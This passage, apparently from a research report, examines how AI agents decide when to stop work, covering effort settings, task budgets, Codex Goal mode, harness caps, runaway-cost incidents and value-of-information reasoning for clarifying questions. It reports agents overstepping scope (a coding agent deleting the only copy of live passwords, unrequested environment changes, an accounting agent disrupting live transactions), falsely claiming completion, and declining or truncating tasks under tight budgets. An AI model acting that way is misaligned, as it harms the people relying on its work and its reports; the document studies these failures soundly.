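| A critic program from existing agent software | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| The same critic, with software that can attempt a recovery | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| A language model that read the whole record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| The evidence checker | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Using a language model as the judge reduced premature stops but made agents continue needlessly, and it led to the fewest supported answers. The evidence checker avoided both stopping errors.

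The checker was much better at preventing false claims of completion than at getting the work done. Judging by the figures, agents under the checker finished 31 of the 66 incomplete cases, against 26 under the second method in the table. In the other 35, they stopped without a supported answer but did not claim to have one. The battery maker's owner would still need the German sales figure, but a report that marks it as missing is safer to use than one that gives the wrong figure.

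Compared with the second method, the checker used on average 0.9 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. That is less than one cent for each premature stop it prevented, which is cheap for almost any purpose. This excludes the work of writing the contract, which is probably the largest expense in an open-ended job.

The study also used only one model set-up, and many of the faults matched what the checker looks for. On three kinds of fault that were not in the original design, the checker still allowed no premature stops in 18 runs, while the second method allowed six. A larger limitation is that the checker can only check answers that a fixed set of calculations can derive from recorded evidence. It could confirm the total in a sales table, but not that the chapter on safety rules is thorough enough for this owner.

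### Detecting the end and choosing it

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers fixed the end state before the agent began. A lamp had to be on, a phone line had to work, or a certificate had to satisfy a contract. The agents had to detect that state, but did not have to decide how good a result should be for a particular principal.

The search experiment shows how much easier this makes the problem. After five useless results, the small models would have been right 15% to 17% of the time if they had answered, and at most 7% of the time if they had kept searching. Answering was therefore better even if searches were free, so the agent could decide to stop without knowing what its principal valued.

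In real research, more work usually helps a little. Suppose ten more searches would cost €4 and raise the chance of finding last year's Portuguese sales figures from 15% to 25%. The searches are worth making only if the figures are worth more than €40 to the owner.

The research tasks from Fei and colleagues come closest to open-ended work, since 70 of the 100 have no measurable target. For these, the judge assessed whether the agent's process was rigorous and consistent. This is a reasonable way to find unsound research, but it ignores the resources more work would take and who wanted the result. A literature search counts as too shallow if it misses important sources, even if the requester wanted only a quick overview and would not have paid for more. An uncorrected flaw is less ambiguous, because few principals would want a headline result that the agent itself considers meaningless.

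None of the six studies measured whether the people who commissioned the work thought the agent stopped at the right time. Researchers could test this directly by showing principals successive drafts of a report, with the cost of each, asking which draft they would have stopped at, and comparing their choices with the agent's. The principals would need to spend their own money or time on the extra work, because most people would accept a longer and better-checked draft if it were free.

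## Who decides when the principal states no budget or end condition?

Suppose the battery maker types "Research the European market and write a report" into an app and says nothing about hours, money or length. The agent will still stop somewhere. Where it stops depends on defaults, the budgets, priorities and stopping rules that apply when the principal has stated none. A default can come from five places:

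| Source | Example | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A habit of checking every figure twice | Nobody directly, though tests can measure it | The vendor of the model |
| The vendor's settings | Medium effort unless a request specifies otherwise | Anyone who reads the documentation | The developer, and the user if the app has a control for it |
| The harness | A limit of 20 steps | People who read its code or documentation | The developer |
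| The developer's instructions | "Keep answers short" | The developer, and users if the developer publishes them | The developer |
| The agent's own guess | Eight subagents on competitors, one on safety rules | The user, if the agent shows its plan | The user, by correcting the plan |

A vendor that builds its own app, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, controls the first four, while the owner of a small firm may control only the last. Even then, the owner must notice the guess first.

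### Habits from training

Training can give a model a stopping rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose training awards 1 point for a solved task and subtracts 0.001 points for every thousand tokens. Ideally, the model learns to continue only while the next thousand tokens raise its chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. For a task worth $20, this amounts to a price of $0.02 per thousand tokens, which is what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5's output according to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. For a task worth $2,000, it amounts to $2, a hundred times the real price, so the model would stop much too early. A reward for thoroughness could instead make the model work too long on the $20 task.

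There is little public evidence about the rewards vendors use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists training among the company's tools for making Claude Opus 4.7 less verbose, but doesn't describe the reward. Comparisons between models provide indirect evidence. In the coding experiment by Bai and colleagues, some models used far more tokens than others on the same bugs with the same harness. The difference must come from the models, but it could reflect skill as well as a learned habit of working longer.

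### Effort settings

Anthropic lets developers shift these habits with a setting called effort, which has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects everything the model writes, including reasoning and tool calls. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls and may skip reasoning on simple problems. If a request doesn't specify a level, most Claude models use high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use medium.

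The same level can mean different amounts of work in different models. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 did at the same level. The default also differs, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level drops from high to medium. Anthropic therefore advises developers to test several levels on their own tasks whenever they change models. This is good advice for a company that runs thousands of similar jobs, but it is less useful to the battery maker, which is commissioning only one report.

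More effort usually helps, but not always. Anthropic warns that max effort on Fable 5.2 often brings only a small gain over xhigh. *openJiuwen* (Huawei's openJiuwen team, 2026) compares published results for Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple coding harness. On bugs that a programmer could fix within 15 minutes, the model solved 89% at high effort and 85% at medium. On bugs that would take one to four hours, it solved 15 of 42 at high effort and 18 at medium. The team suggests that long reasoning left less room in the context window for the code and test results, though a difference of three bugs could also be due to chance.

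### The case for a default, and who gains from it

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen, and because it used up customers' usage limits. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and a more visible effort control, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the change on April 7 and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

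The fact that most users kept the default is therefore weak evidence that it suited them. Some may have been content, while others may not have connected the worse results with the setting. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that people who paid for the Pro version of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, or who used the Claude desktop app, couldn't change the default at the time.

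Vendors have a reasonable case for choosing a default. They can measure speed and quality over far more tasks than any one customer, and few customers want to run tests before asking a question. Anthropic described high effort on Opus 4.8 as the best overall balance of quality and user experience. In its guide to the effort setting, it makes a similar case for defaults in general but adds that no single balance fits all work. A default that works well on average can still be a poor fit for the battery maker, whose board might need an answer in an hour or lose a great deal from one wrong figure.

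Critics worry that vendors choose defaults for their own benefit. A vendor that charges by the token earns more from a thorough agent, but under a flat subscription each extra token costs the vendor money, so it would gain from a less thorough one. Nolan reported speculation that Anthropic had lowered the default because it was short of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company doesn't degrade its models to serve demand, and the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said the change responded to complaints about token use. The change would have saved computing power under either explanation, so the motive can't be inferred from that saving.

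Revenue alone doesn't explain later decisions either. After the reversal, Opus 4.7 defaulted to xhigh in Claude Code, which many people use on a subscription, but only to high for developers who call the model directly and pay by the token. A vendor trying to sell more tokens would have done the reverse. Anthropic also advertises that work billed by the token costs about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because the newer model uses fewer tokens per task. Competition may explain this. Business customers had criticised Fable 5's high token use and the resulting bills (Fortune, 2026). But customers can only object to waste they notice, and someone who receives one market report has no cheaper version to compare it with.

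### Task budgets

Anthropic's task budgets set a token total for the whole job, which effort does not. The total covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model receives a running countdown, which it uses to prioritise its work and to finish with a summary instead of breaking off in the middle.

In Anthropic's example, a developer gives Claude 100,000 tokens to check some software for security problems:

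1. Claude reasons and calls a tool, using 5,000 tokens. About 95,000 remain.
2. The tool returns 2,800 tokens of results, and Claude uses another 4,000 to respond. About 88,200 remain.
3. A second tool returns 1,200 tokens, and Claude writes a report of 6,000. About 81,000 remain.

The developer's software resends the whole conversation at each turn, but the countdown counts each piece of text only once. The countdown therefore doesn't measure the bill, which also covers the repeated text, usually at a discount. Only the model can see the countdown, so a developer who wants to track spending has to add up the tokens separately.

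The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting limits the output of each request and cuts the model off at that limit. The smallest task budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, which it also gives as an example of a budget clearly too small for several hours of coding. With a budget that is clearly too small, Claude may decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. If a developer sees unexpected refusals after setting a budget, Anthropic advises raising it before changing anything else.

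Anthropic recommends that developers choose a budget by running a representative set of tasks without one, recording how many tokens each task uses, then starting at the 99th percentile and adjusting from there. This is a sensible way to avoid refusals, but it bases the budget on what the agent already tends to use rather than on what the work is worth. If training has made the agent check too much, the budget will leave room for the excess checking.

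A visible countdown may also make a model finish too soon. A copy of Anthropic's prompting guide for Fable 5 on the site jc-aiwiki advises developers to avoid showing the model how many tokens remain. If they must show it, the guide advises telling the model that it has plenty of room and shouldn't stop on that account. This advice concerns space in the context window rather than spending.

Task budgets are still in beta, and few ordinary users can set one. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation lists Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 as supported models, and its newer documentation adds Opus 5.5. Developers who call a supported model directly can set a task budget. The June documentation excludes Claude Code and Cowork, so the battery maker can't set one in either product.

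### Goal mode in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a Goal mode that makes the end condition explicit. The text of the goal serves as both the first instruction and the completion criterion, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. After each turn, Codex compares the evidence with the goal and continues if the work isn't finished. Its guide to goals recommends six parts, which the battery maker could fill in like this:

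| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | A report on Germany, France and the Netherlands, with ten competitors |
| Verification surface | The evidence that proves it | A source for every figure |
| Constraints | What the work must not damage | The firm's expansion plans stay secret |
| Boundaries | Which tools and data the agent may use | Public sources only |
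| Iteration policy | How to choose the next step | Work on the country with the fewest figures |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up and report | No valid source remains to try |

OpenAI advises against using Goal mode when the completion condition is vague. "Make this better" gives Codex no reliable completion condition, and "Refactor this code" is weak without tests and a description of the result. For the original request, the owner would first have to decide what counts as finished. Codex can help by drafting the goal, but if the owner accepts the draft without reading it, the agent has set its own completion condition.

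According to *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, an analysis of the source code by the developer 60ke, the model can mark a goal as complete when the evidence supports it, or as blocked. Only the user or the system can pause a goal or record that it has reached a limit. The model therefore can't relabel a goal that has run out of budget as complete, though it could still wrongly mark the goal complete before the budget runs out.

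The instructions to the model, in a copy published on the Chinese programming site CSDN, tell it to set a token budget only when someone explicitly asks for one. Without a budget, Codex keeps going until it judges the goal complete or blocked, the user stops it, or the account reaches its usage limit, which then serves as the budget. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* that a 12-hour run can use over 70% of a Pro subscriber's weekly quota. Developers can now configure a limit, and Vaughan's example sets it at 500,000 tokens, with a reminder to the model every 50,000.

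A goal without a budget implies that the outcome is worth any amount of effort. If the goal is to find ten competitors, and nine are easy to find but the tenth takes six hours, Codex should spend the six hours.

### Limits and stop signals in the harness

Developers who build their own agents usually start from a framework, which has its own stopping rules. In most of the 17 frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the model's own output normally ends the run. In three others (LlamaIndex, Semantic Kernel and Dify), the software decides. CrewAI's documentation gives a maximum number of iterations but no rule for normal completion. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for variety rather than at random, so the count doesn't measure how common each rule is among all agents.

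A developer who never looks at the cap accepts the default, and defaults vary widely. Semantic Kernel stops after 5 iterations, and Vercel's AI SDK after 20 steps. Among products whose source code the researchers read, Home Assistant allows 10 rounds of tool calls and OpenHands allows 500 iterations. Iterations, steps and rounds aren't identical units, but a cap of 5 or 20 would probably cut the market report short, while 500 would hardly limit it.

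The stop signal can also change the result. Wang and colleagues ran eight models through 12 scripted scenarios with two kinds of harness. One required the model to end its messages with a marker for the stage of the task, and the other treated a message without a tool call as the end of the turn. The first completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than the second, and 22.7% of its runs ended because the model left out the marker. In the second, 45.5% of runs stalled when the agent wrote a message instead of acting. The instructions differed too, so the stop signal may not explain the whole gap.

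Huawei's openJiuwen, an open-source harness for coding agents, keeps the reasons for stopping separate. After each round of work, an evaluator returns one of three verdicts: continue, complete or blocked. A separate test checks whether the run has reached a limit on attempts, time or resources. If Φₜ is the verdict after round *t*, and *g*ₜ is 1 when the run has reached a limit and 0 otherwise, the run stops at

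*T* = min{*t* : Φₜ ≠ continue or *g*ₜ = 1}

The developer chooses whether the agent, an independent evaluator, or both give the verdict. The battery maker could therefore tell a finished report from one cut short because the money ran out. The verdict can still be wrong, and *openJiuwen* tests the whole system without isolating this part.

Docker's agent software has no budget unless the developer adds one. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time, any of which can end a run. Several agents can share a cap. Otherwise, an agent could multiply its allowance by creating subagents. Twenty subagents with separate caps of $0.50 could spend $10. The software checks the caps only between turns, so a run can go slightly over. In Docker's example, a run spent $0.0312 against a limit of $0.03. When a cap ends a run, the software records that reason separately from normal completion.

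Developers also write instructions that affect how much an agent does. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed that the line made coding worse, with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed it after four days. A user who noticed the drop would have had little chance of tracing it to that line.

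### One setting for many tradeoffs

A token cap limits how many tokens an agent uses, but not what it uses them for. The battery maker's agent could stay within a 100,000-token budget by covering eight countries and checking nothing, or by covering two and checking everything. Similarly, Docker's shared caps don't prioritize among subagents. The subagent that uses the shared budget first leaves less for the others, whether or not its work matters more.

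The effort setting combines even more choices. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask for more context than to spend tokens working something out. A low setting therefore saves tokens by using more of the user's attention. An owner who has little money and no time to answer questions can't express both limits with this setting.

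Lower effort also tends to reduce planning and verification. If the owner wants a short report in which every figure is right, low effort may reduce the checking that matters most. High effort would bring more checking, but it might also expand the report beyond what the owner asked for, which Anthropic lists as a sign of too much effort.

*openJiuwen* makes the same simplification in a formula. It describes the value of a run as the expected sum of

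*r*ₜ − *λ* × *cost*ₜ

over all its rounds, where *r*ₜ is the benefit of round *t* and *λ* is the weight on its cost. A single *λ* covers money, waiting time and computation together, and *r*ₜ already includes every judgement about breadth and accuracy. The team presents the formula as a way of thinking about the design, not as something the software calculates, so no user has to supply either value. The harness still has to decide how much to do. In one of the team's examples, a lead agent checks the remaining budget and uses it to choose how many workers to start.

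Simple settings are still useful. In the earlier example, splitting the hours evenly lost only about 5%, so a balanced default can serve many people fairly well. A user can also add a sentence to the request, such as "check every price, but skip the smaller countries", to state a priority that an effort level can't express. Without such a sentence, the agent has to guess which countries to drop when tokens run short, and the user may not be able to tell from the finished report that any were dropped.

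## What goes wrong when the defaults stay unstated?

When the principal states no budget or end condition, an agent can waste resources through mechanical failures or value failures. In a mechanical failure, it spends them on something no principal would want, such as reading the same sales table four hundred times. In a value failure, it works competently but trades off money, time and quality differently from how its principal would. The battery maker's agent might spend six hours perfecting the Portuguese figures when the owner needed those hours for the grant application, though another owner might have been delighted with the same work.

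### Loops and automatic payments

In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes an agent that got stuck in a loop. Before a trip to Europe, he asked OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project that a software glitch had erased. The agent kept reviewing the same data on his home computer, which he rarely checked because his connection was poor. OpenAI charged his card $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The total came to almost $500, and he got no refund.

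The loop was a fault in the agent, but a default determined its cost. Albergotti had never limited the automatic top-ups, so the account kept buying credit. Codex, which had written the project's prompt, later wrote that it had taken the prompt "too literally".

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had a similar surprise. According to Mint, he was at dinner when he discovered that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. His account refilled in steps of $1,000 without requiring approval. Many Maxio employees must ask before exceeding their spending limits, but Jenkins has no such limit.

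This case is harder to classify. Jenkins blamed part of the spending on the agent's own mistakes, which nobody would want to pay for. But he also said users can encourage an agent to keep exploring an idea until it takes the task somewhere they never intended. Some of that exploration might have been worth the money to someone else.

An accounting agent at a financial-services company got stuck in a much more expensive loop. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports the case, citing *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security firm. The agent's job was to resolve anomalies in the company's ledger, according to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026).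 When it came across a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept retrying to force a correction. No attacker was involved. The agent averaged about four calls a second at more than $3 each, too fast for anyone reading a daily bill to intervene.

### Uber's AI budget

An organisation can overspend even when no agent is stuck in a loop. In April 2026 Uber said it had used up its AI budget for the whole year. Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high* attributes this to a surge in the use of coding tools, particularly Claude Code. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, with a dashboard to track spending and a way to request more.

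Other technology companies had encouraged heavy use. Meta ranked employees by how many tokens they used and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend", Mint reports. A leaderboard like this gives employees more reason to use tokens than they would have if tokens were merely free. Meta and Amazon have since dropped their leaderboards. In August, Uber's technology chief said that the phase of maximal AI spending was ending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*).

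Uber may well have got good value for its money, but its managers had trouble telling. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said that 25% of the company's code submissions had come through Claude Code in one quarter. He found it very hard to connect that figure with 25% more useful features for customers. Uber could count tokens and code submissions, but it couldn't observe what its engineers would have built if the same money and time had been spent differently.

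### Work beyond the request

An agent can use its budget at the wrong rate by doing things nobody asked for. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 episodes that the conversations supported.

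In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent went beyond the task. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, and others added infrastructure or redesigned parts of the software during a small job. In 27%, the agent misread what the developer wanted. Nearly half of those misreadings followed a request that left out something important. For example, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages. The agent plausibly assumed infinite scrolling and built it without mentioning the assumption.

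In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving a boundary unstated. They gave agents harmless tasks in two versions, identical except for a paragraph describing what the agent was allowed to do. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

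On the paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. Removing the paragraph raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model tested in several harnesses. The harness mattered even more. With OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the rate was between 0.2% and 4.5%, depending on the model. With Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, it was between 5.4% and 27.7%.

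Every task in this benchmark contained a trap, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. They are still good evidence that stating the scope helps. But Qu and colleagues suspect that agents given the paragraph match their actions to its wording instead of working out what the user would want. Agents could then still cross a boundary that the user forgets to write down. Asking before continuing also takes up the user's attention, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

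Tests of the finished product can miss unrequested changes completely. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, had agents write a missing function from its description and recorded what else they did. These are some of the results:

| Agent and model | Failed the task | Altered the description | Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | Used excessive resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
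| smolagents, GPT-5 | 9.5% | 50.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 18.0% | 59.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.0% | 1.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Claude Code almost always completed the task, but in about one run in ten it changed the computing environment more than the task required (installing an unneeded package would count). Most of those runs would get full marks on a benchmark that checked only task completion. The harness also affects mechanical failures. GPT-5 used excessive resources, for instance by repeating failed commands, in 1% of runs with smolagents and 35% with Agno. These models date from 2025, so current rates are probably different.

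### Qualities that nobody mentions

An agent can also do too little of something the principal took for granted. Software has to work now and be easy for someone to understand and change later, but few requests mention the second requirement. Do and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents' changes made code more complex and added unnecessary functions that human reviewers then removed. The agents satisfied the request but left other people with extra work. The battery maker would have the same problem with a report whose figures came from a spreadsheet that nobody else could update.

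Principals also seldom mention their own time in requests. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of episodes did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust, and only 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. This is reassuring about safety but less so about budgets, because a developer's attention is often scarcer than tokens. Where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases. The study didn't measure how long the corrections took.

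Tang and colleagues also cite an analysis of about 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final version. Some of the discarded code was probably useful as a draft, but a developer still had to read much of it before deciding to throw it away.

Suppose an agent's habit of adding explanations makes a report ten pages longer. The extra tokens cost €0.50, which is all that a token budget includes, but the owner also spends 20 minutes reading the pages. If the owner's time is worth €60 an hour, the reading costs €20, forty times as much as the tokens.

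### Why value failures are harder to see

A loop leaves obvious traces, such as thousands of nearly identical calls and an unusual bill. Wrong priorities are harder to notice, because every step in the agent's log can look sensible and the result looks finished. In the earlier example, swapping the weights on coverage and fact-checking produced a report worth 22.6 instead of 28.3. The owner couldn't measure that loss without the better report, which the agent never wrote, and might be quite satisfied with the worse one.

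The resources might have been better spent on something other than a report. If the agent spends six extra hours researching Portugal and this makes the firm's grant application late, the owner will notice the missed deadline but may not realize that the research caused it.

People can detect these losses when they have something to compare against. Users noticed that Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort partly because they had used the same tool at the higher setting. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. In its optimisation tasks, only 13 of 25 runs scored higher than the version they started from. The other 12 were identifiable because the benchmark scored both versions. A customer with a single finished product usually can't make that comparison.

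Public records of AI failures also include only those that someone noticed. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 19 incidents of financial harm, including runaway bills and trading agents that lost money, and 65 in which agents deleted data or code. Tang and colleagues include only problems that a developer mentioned in the conversation, so their data omit problems that developers fixed themselves without mentioning them. A low count of value failures is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

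### When one default governs thousands of tasks

Small errors can be expensive when an agent repeats them. In the earlier example where an hour is worth 1 unit elsewhere, an agent that works for 10 hours instead of 8 loses the owner about 0.11 units of value. At €100 a unit, that is €11, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon correcting the error. Across 10,000 similar reports, the loss is about €110,000.

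The loss is only 1.4% of the gain however many reports there are, but one afternoon of testing may be enough to find a better default for all 10,000 reports. A correction too small to be worthwhile for a single owner can therefore be very worthwhile for a vendor or a large firm.

Shared defaults also push errors in the same direction. If people chose the hours for each job separately, and were equally likely to be an hour too high or an hour too low, their total over 10,000 jobs would typically be off by only about 100 hours. A default that is six minutes too long on every job adds 1,000 hours. The separate choices would still waste time on some jobs and cut others short, but they wouldn't lead the organisation to use too much time overall.

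An average can hide a large loss for a minority. Suppose that an hour spent elsewhere is worth 1 unit to 8,000 owners and 2 units to the other 2,000, and that the default is 8 hours for everyone. The majority get the best possible net gain, 8 units each. The minority gain nothing and miss out on 4 units each, as in the earlier example. At €100 a unit, that is €800,000 in total. The average gain is still 6.4 units out of a possible 7.2, so a vendor could easily conclude that the default works.

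How much money an unstated default can waste depends on how heavily a firm uses AI. The payment-card company Ramp estimates that the top 1% of its clients by AI spending per employee pay about $7,450 per employee each month, while the median client pays $11, according to Mint's article on the leaderboards. For the median client, a default that doubled the bill would add only $11 per employee each month, though it might still waste employees' time.

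### What a hard cap prevents

Hard spending caps work well against loops. Churchill argues for a ceiling that software checks before every paid call, because a dashboard shows the spending only afterwards. At its average rate, the accounting agent would have hit a $1,000 ceiling after about 300 calls, in little more than a minute. A limit on top-ups would have protected Albergotti, who recommends one to his readers.

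The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent whose source kept suggesting more topics to investigate, as SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports. Without effective limits, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10 and stopped only because the demonstration ended there. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off, it made one call and spent $0.02. One call is unlikely to answer a research question, so the limits probably saved money without getting the user a result.

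A budget cap has to cover the whole job, because every request can stay within its own limit while the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars. The security organisation OWASP warns that the cost per turn can rise from a tenth of a cent to about 50 cents by the hundredth turn, as the agent rereads a growing history.

The limit also has to stay in place. Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, believed his Google account had a $250 cap. After attackers misused the account, he woke up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars, according to *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time — even Google* (2026). Google had automatically moved the account to a tier with a much higher ceiling. It later refunded the money. No agent caused this bill, but the same change would have removed the protection against a runaway agent.

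Spending caps do little to prevent harmful actions that use few tokens, such as deleting a file of passwords. Even with a $1,000 ceiling, the accounting agent could have disrupted transactions during its first minute, because the company had let it write directly to the billing databases. Churchill recommends restricting an agent's permissions as well as its spending, for example by letting it propose corrections that a person or a second check applies.

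A cap can also make value failures worse. Suppose the battery maker's agent plans 8 hours of coverage followed by 2 hours of fact-checking, but a cap it didn't know about stops it after 8. If coverage and fact-checking each have a weight of 4, the report is worth 11.3, because the agent has checked nothing. If the agent had known about the cap, it could have spent 4 hours on each and produced a report worth 16. A cap is most likely to cut the work that an agent leaves until last, which is often checking and tidying up. The owner may not have mentioned that work either, so its absence is easy to miss.

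Uniform caps also apply regardless of what the work is worth. If two engineers reach Uber's limit, the cap stops both, even if another $500 of tokens would save the company $3,000 in one case and $200 in the other. Uber's approval process can fix this, but it takes managers' time and depends on engineers recognising when extra work is worth requesting. Some firms set different limits instead. Rachel Laycock of the consultancy Thoughtworks told Mint that companies often give the most tokens to their core business function, such as the engineers at a technology firm. This roughly directs tokens to where they are worth most, but a project's value can vary as much within a department as between departments.

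By August, Uber had cut its AI costs while usage continued to rise, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). The caps may be only part of the reason, since companies have also been moving routine work to cheaper models. In some cases, Anthropic's Sonnet costs a twentieth as much as its more capable Opus. Lower costs and higher usage also don't show whether customers got more useful features, which was Macdonald's question.

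A few vendors don't charge for effort. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, offers a plan that charges clients only for the queries its support agent resolves. If the agent gets into a loop, Intercom bears the cost. The plan depends on both sides agreeing on what counts as a resolved query, and the vendor gains from a generous definition. For the battery maker's report, the vendor and client would first have to agree on when the European market counts as researched.

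## Can the agent ask for the tradeoffs or infer them?

The battery maker's request doesn't specify what an hour of the agent's time is worth. The agent could ask the owner, or try to infer the answer from the owner's past choices. Asking takes up the owner's time, so it makes sense only when the answer is likely to improve the agent's decisions enough to justify the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

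Suppose coverage and fact-checking each have a weight of 4, and an hour spent elsewhere is worth either 1 or 2, with equal probability. As before, the best plan takes 8 hours if that value is 1, for a net gain of 8, and 2 hours if it is 2, for a net gain of 4. An agent that knows the value gains 6 on average. An agent that doesn't know it should plan for the average value, 1.5, and spend about 1.8 hours on each subtask, for an average gain of 5.33.

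The answer is therefore worth 0.67 units, or about €67 at €100 a unit. If the owner's time is worth €60 an hour, a five-minute question costs €5, so the agent should ask. If the hour were worth either 1 or 1.1 units, the answer would be worth less than €2, and the agent should get on with the report without asking.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected value of the best action under the agent's current beliefs *b*. A question *q* with possible answers *y* is worth

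VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

where *p*(*y*) is the chance of each answer and *b*ᵧ is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The agent asks the best available question if its value exceeds its cost to the user, and otherwise acts. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model is confident enough, but the right confidence threshold differs between tasks. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

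The rule depends on the cost of an interruption, which is another of the principal's tradeoffs. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) simulates users who answer questions only at the beginning, want one question at a time, or don't want any. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people choose between an agent that fits around their work but produces imperfect results and one that does better work but interrupts them. Asking about the cost of every question would create more interruptions, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the report example, the question is worth asking even if it costs the owner €50 instead of €5.

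The agent can also work for two hours before asking and lose nothing, because the first hour on each subtask is worthwhile under either value the owner might place on an hour. If it first completes the 3.6 hours it would plan without an answer, the answer is worth only 0.44, because the agent has already done more work than an owner who values an hour at 2 would want.

An agent can sometimes learn what the user wants better by acting than by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to cases where the user can correct a wrong result afterwards. When corrections were easy, the agent often calculated that a question would add nothing. On household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth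 as many questions. The battery maker's agent can choose a heading without asking, because a bad one is easy to correct, but it has more reason to ask before starting six hours of research, because that time can't be recovered if the research is unwanted.

### Choosing what to ask for

An owner can express a tradeoff in several ways:

| What the owner provides | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
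|---|---|---|
| A total budget, such as 8 hours | The most the owner will spend on the work they expect | How to divide the hours, and what to do if the work goes better or worse than expected |
| A price for time, such as €100 an hour | When more work stops being worthwhile, even after a surprise | How much each part of the work matters, and whether the price holds for many more hours |
| A ranking of goals | Which goal to favour when two conflict | How much of one goal to give up for the other |
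| A choice between sample plans | An upper or lower limit on a tradeoff | The exact rate, and the owner's view of plans the agent didn't show |
| Approval at checkpoints | Whether the next stage looks worthwhile, given the results so far | What the agent does between checkpoints, and whether another next stage would be better |

Rankings are easy to give but are consistent with a wide range of plans. Suppose the agent has 10 hours and the owner ranks coverage above fact-checking, which has a weight of 4. Coverage should get 8 hours if its weight is 8, but only 6.1 if its weight is 5.

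The agent can infer how much an owner values an hour by offering a choice between sample plans. Suppose it offers a 4-hour report and an 8-hour report, each with its time split equally between coverage and fact-checking. The longer report is worth about 4.7 more, so an owner who chooses it must value an hour at less than 1.17, and one who chooses the shorter report must value an hour at more than that. If the only possible values are 1 and 2, a single choice is enough to tell which is correct. This assumes that the owner can tell from a description how good each report would be.

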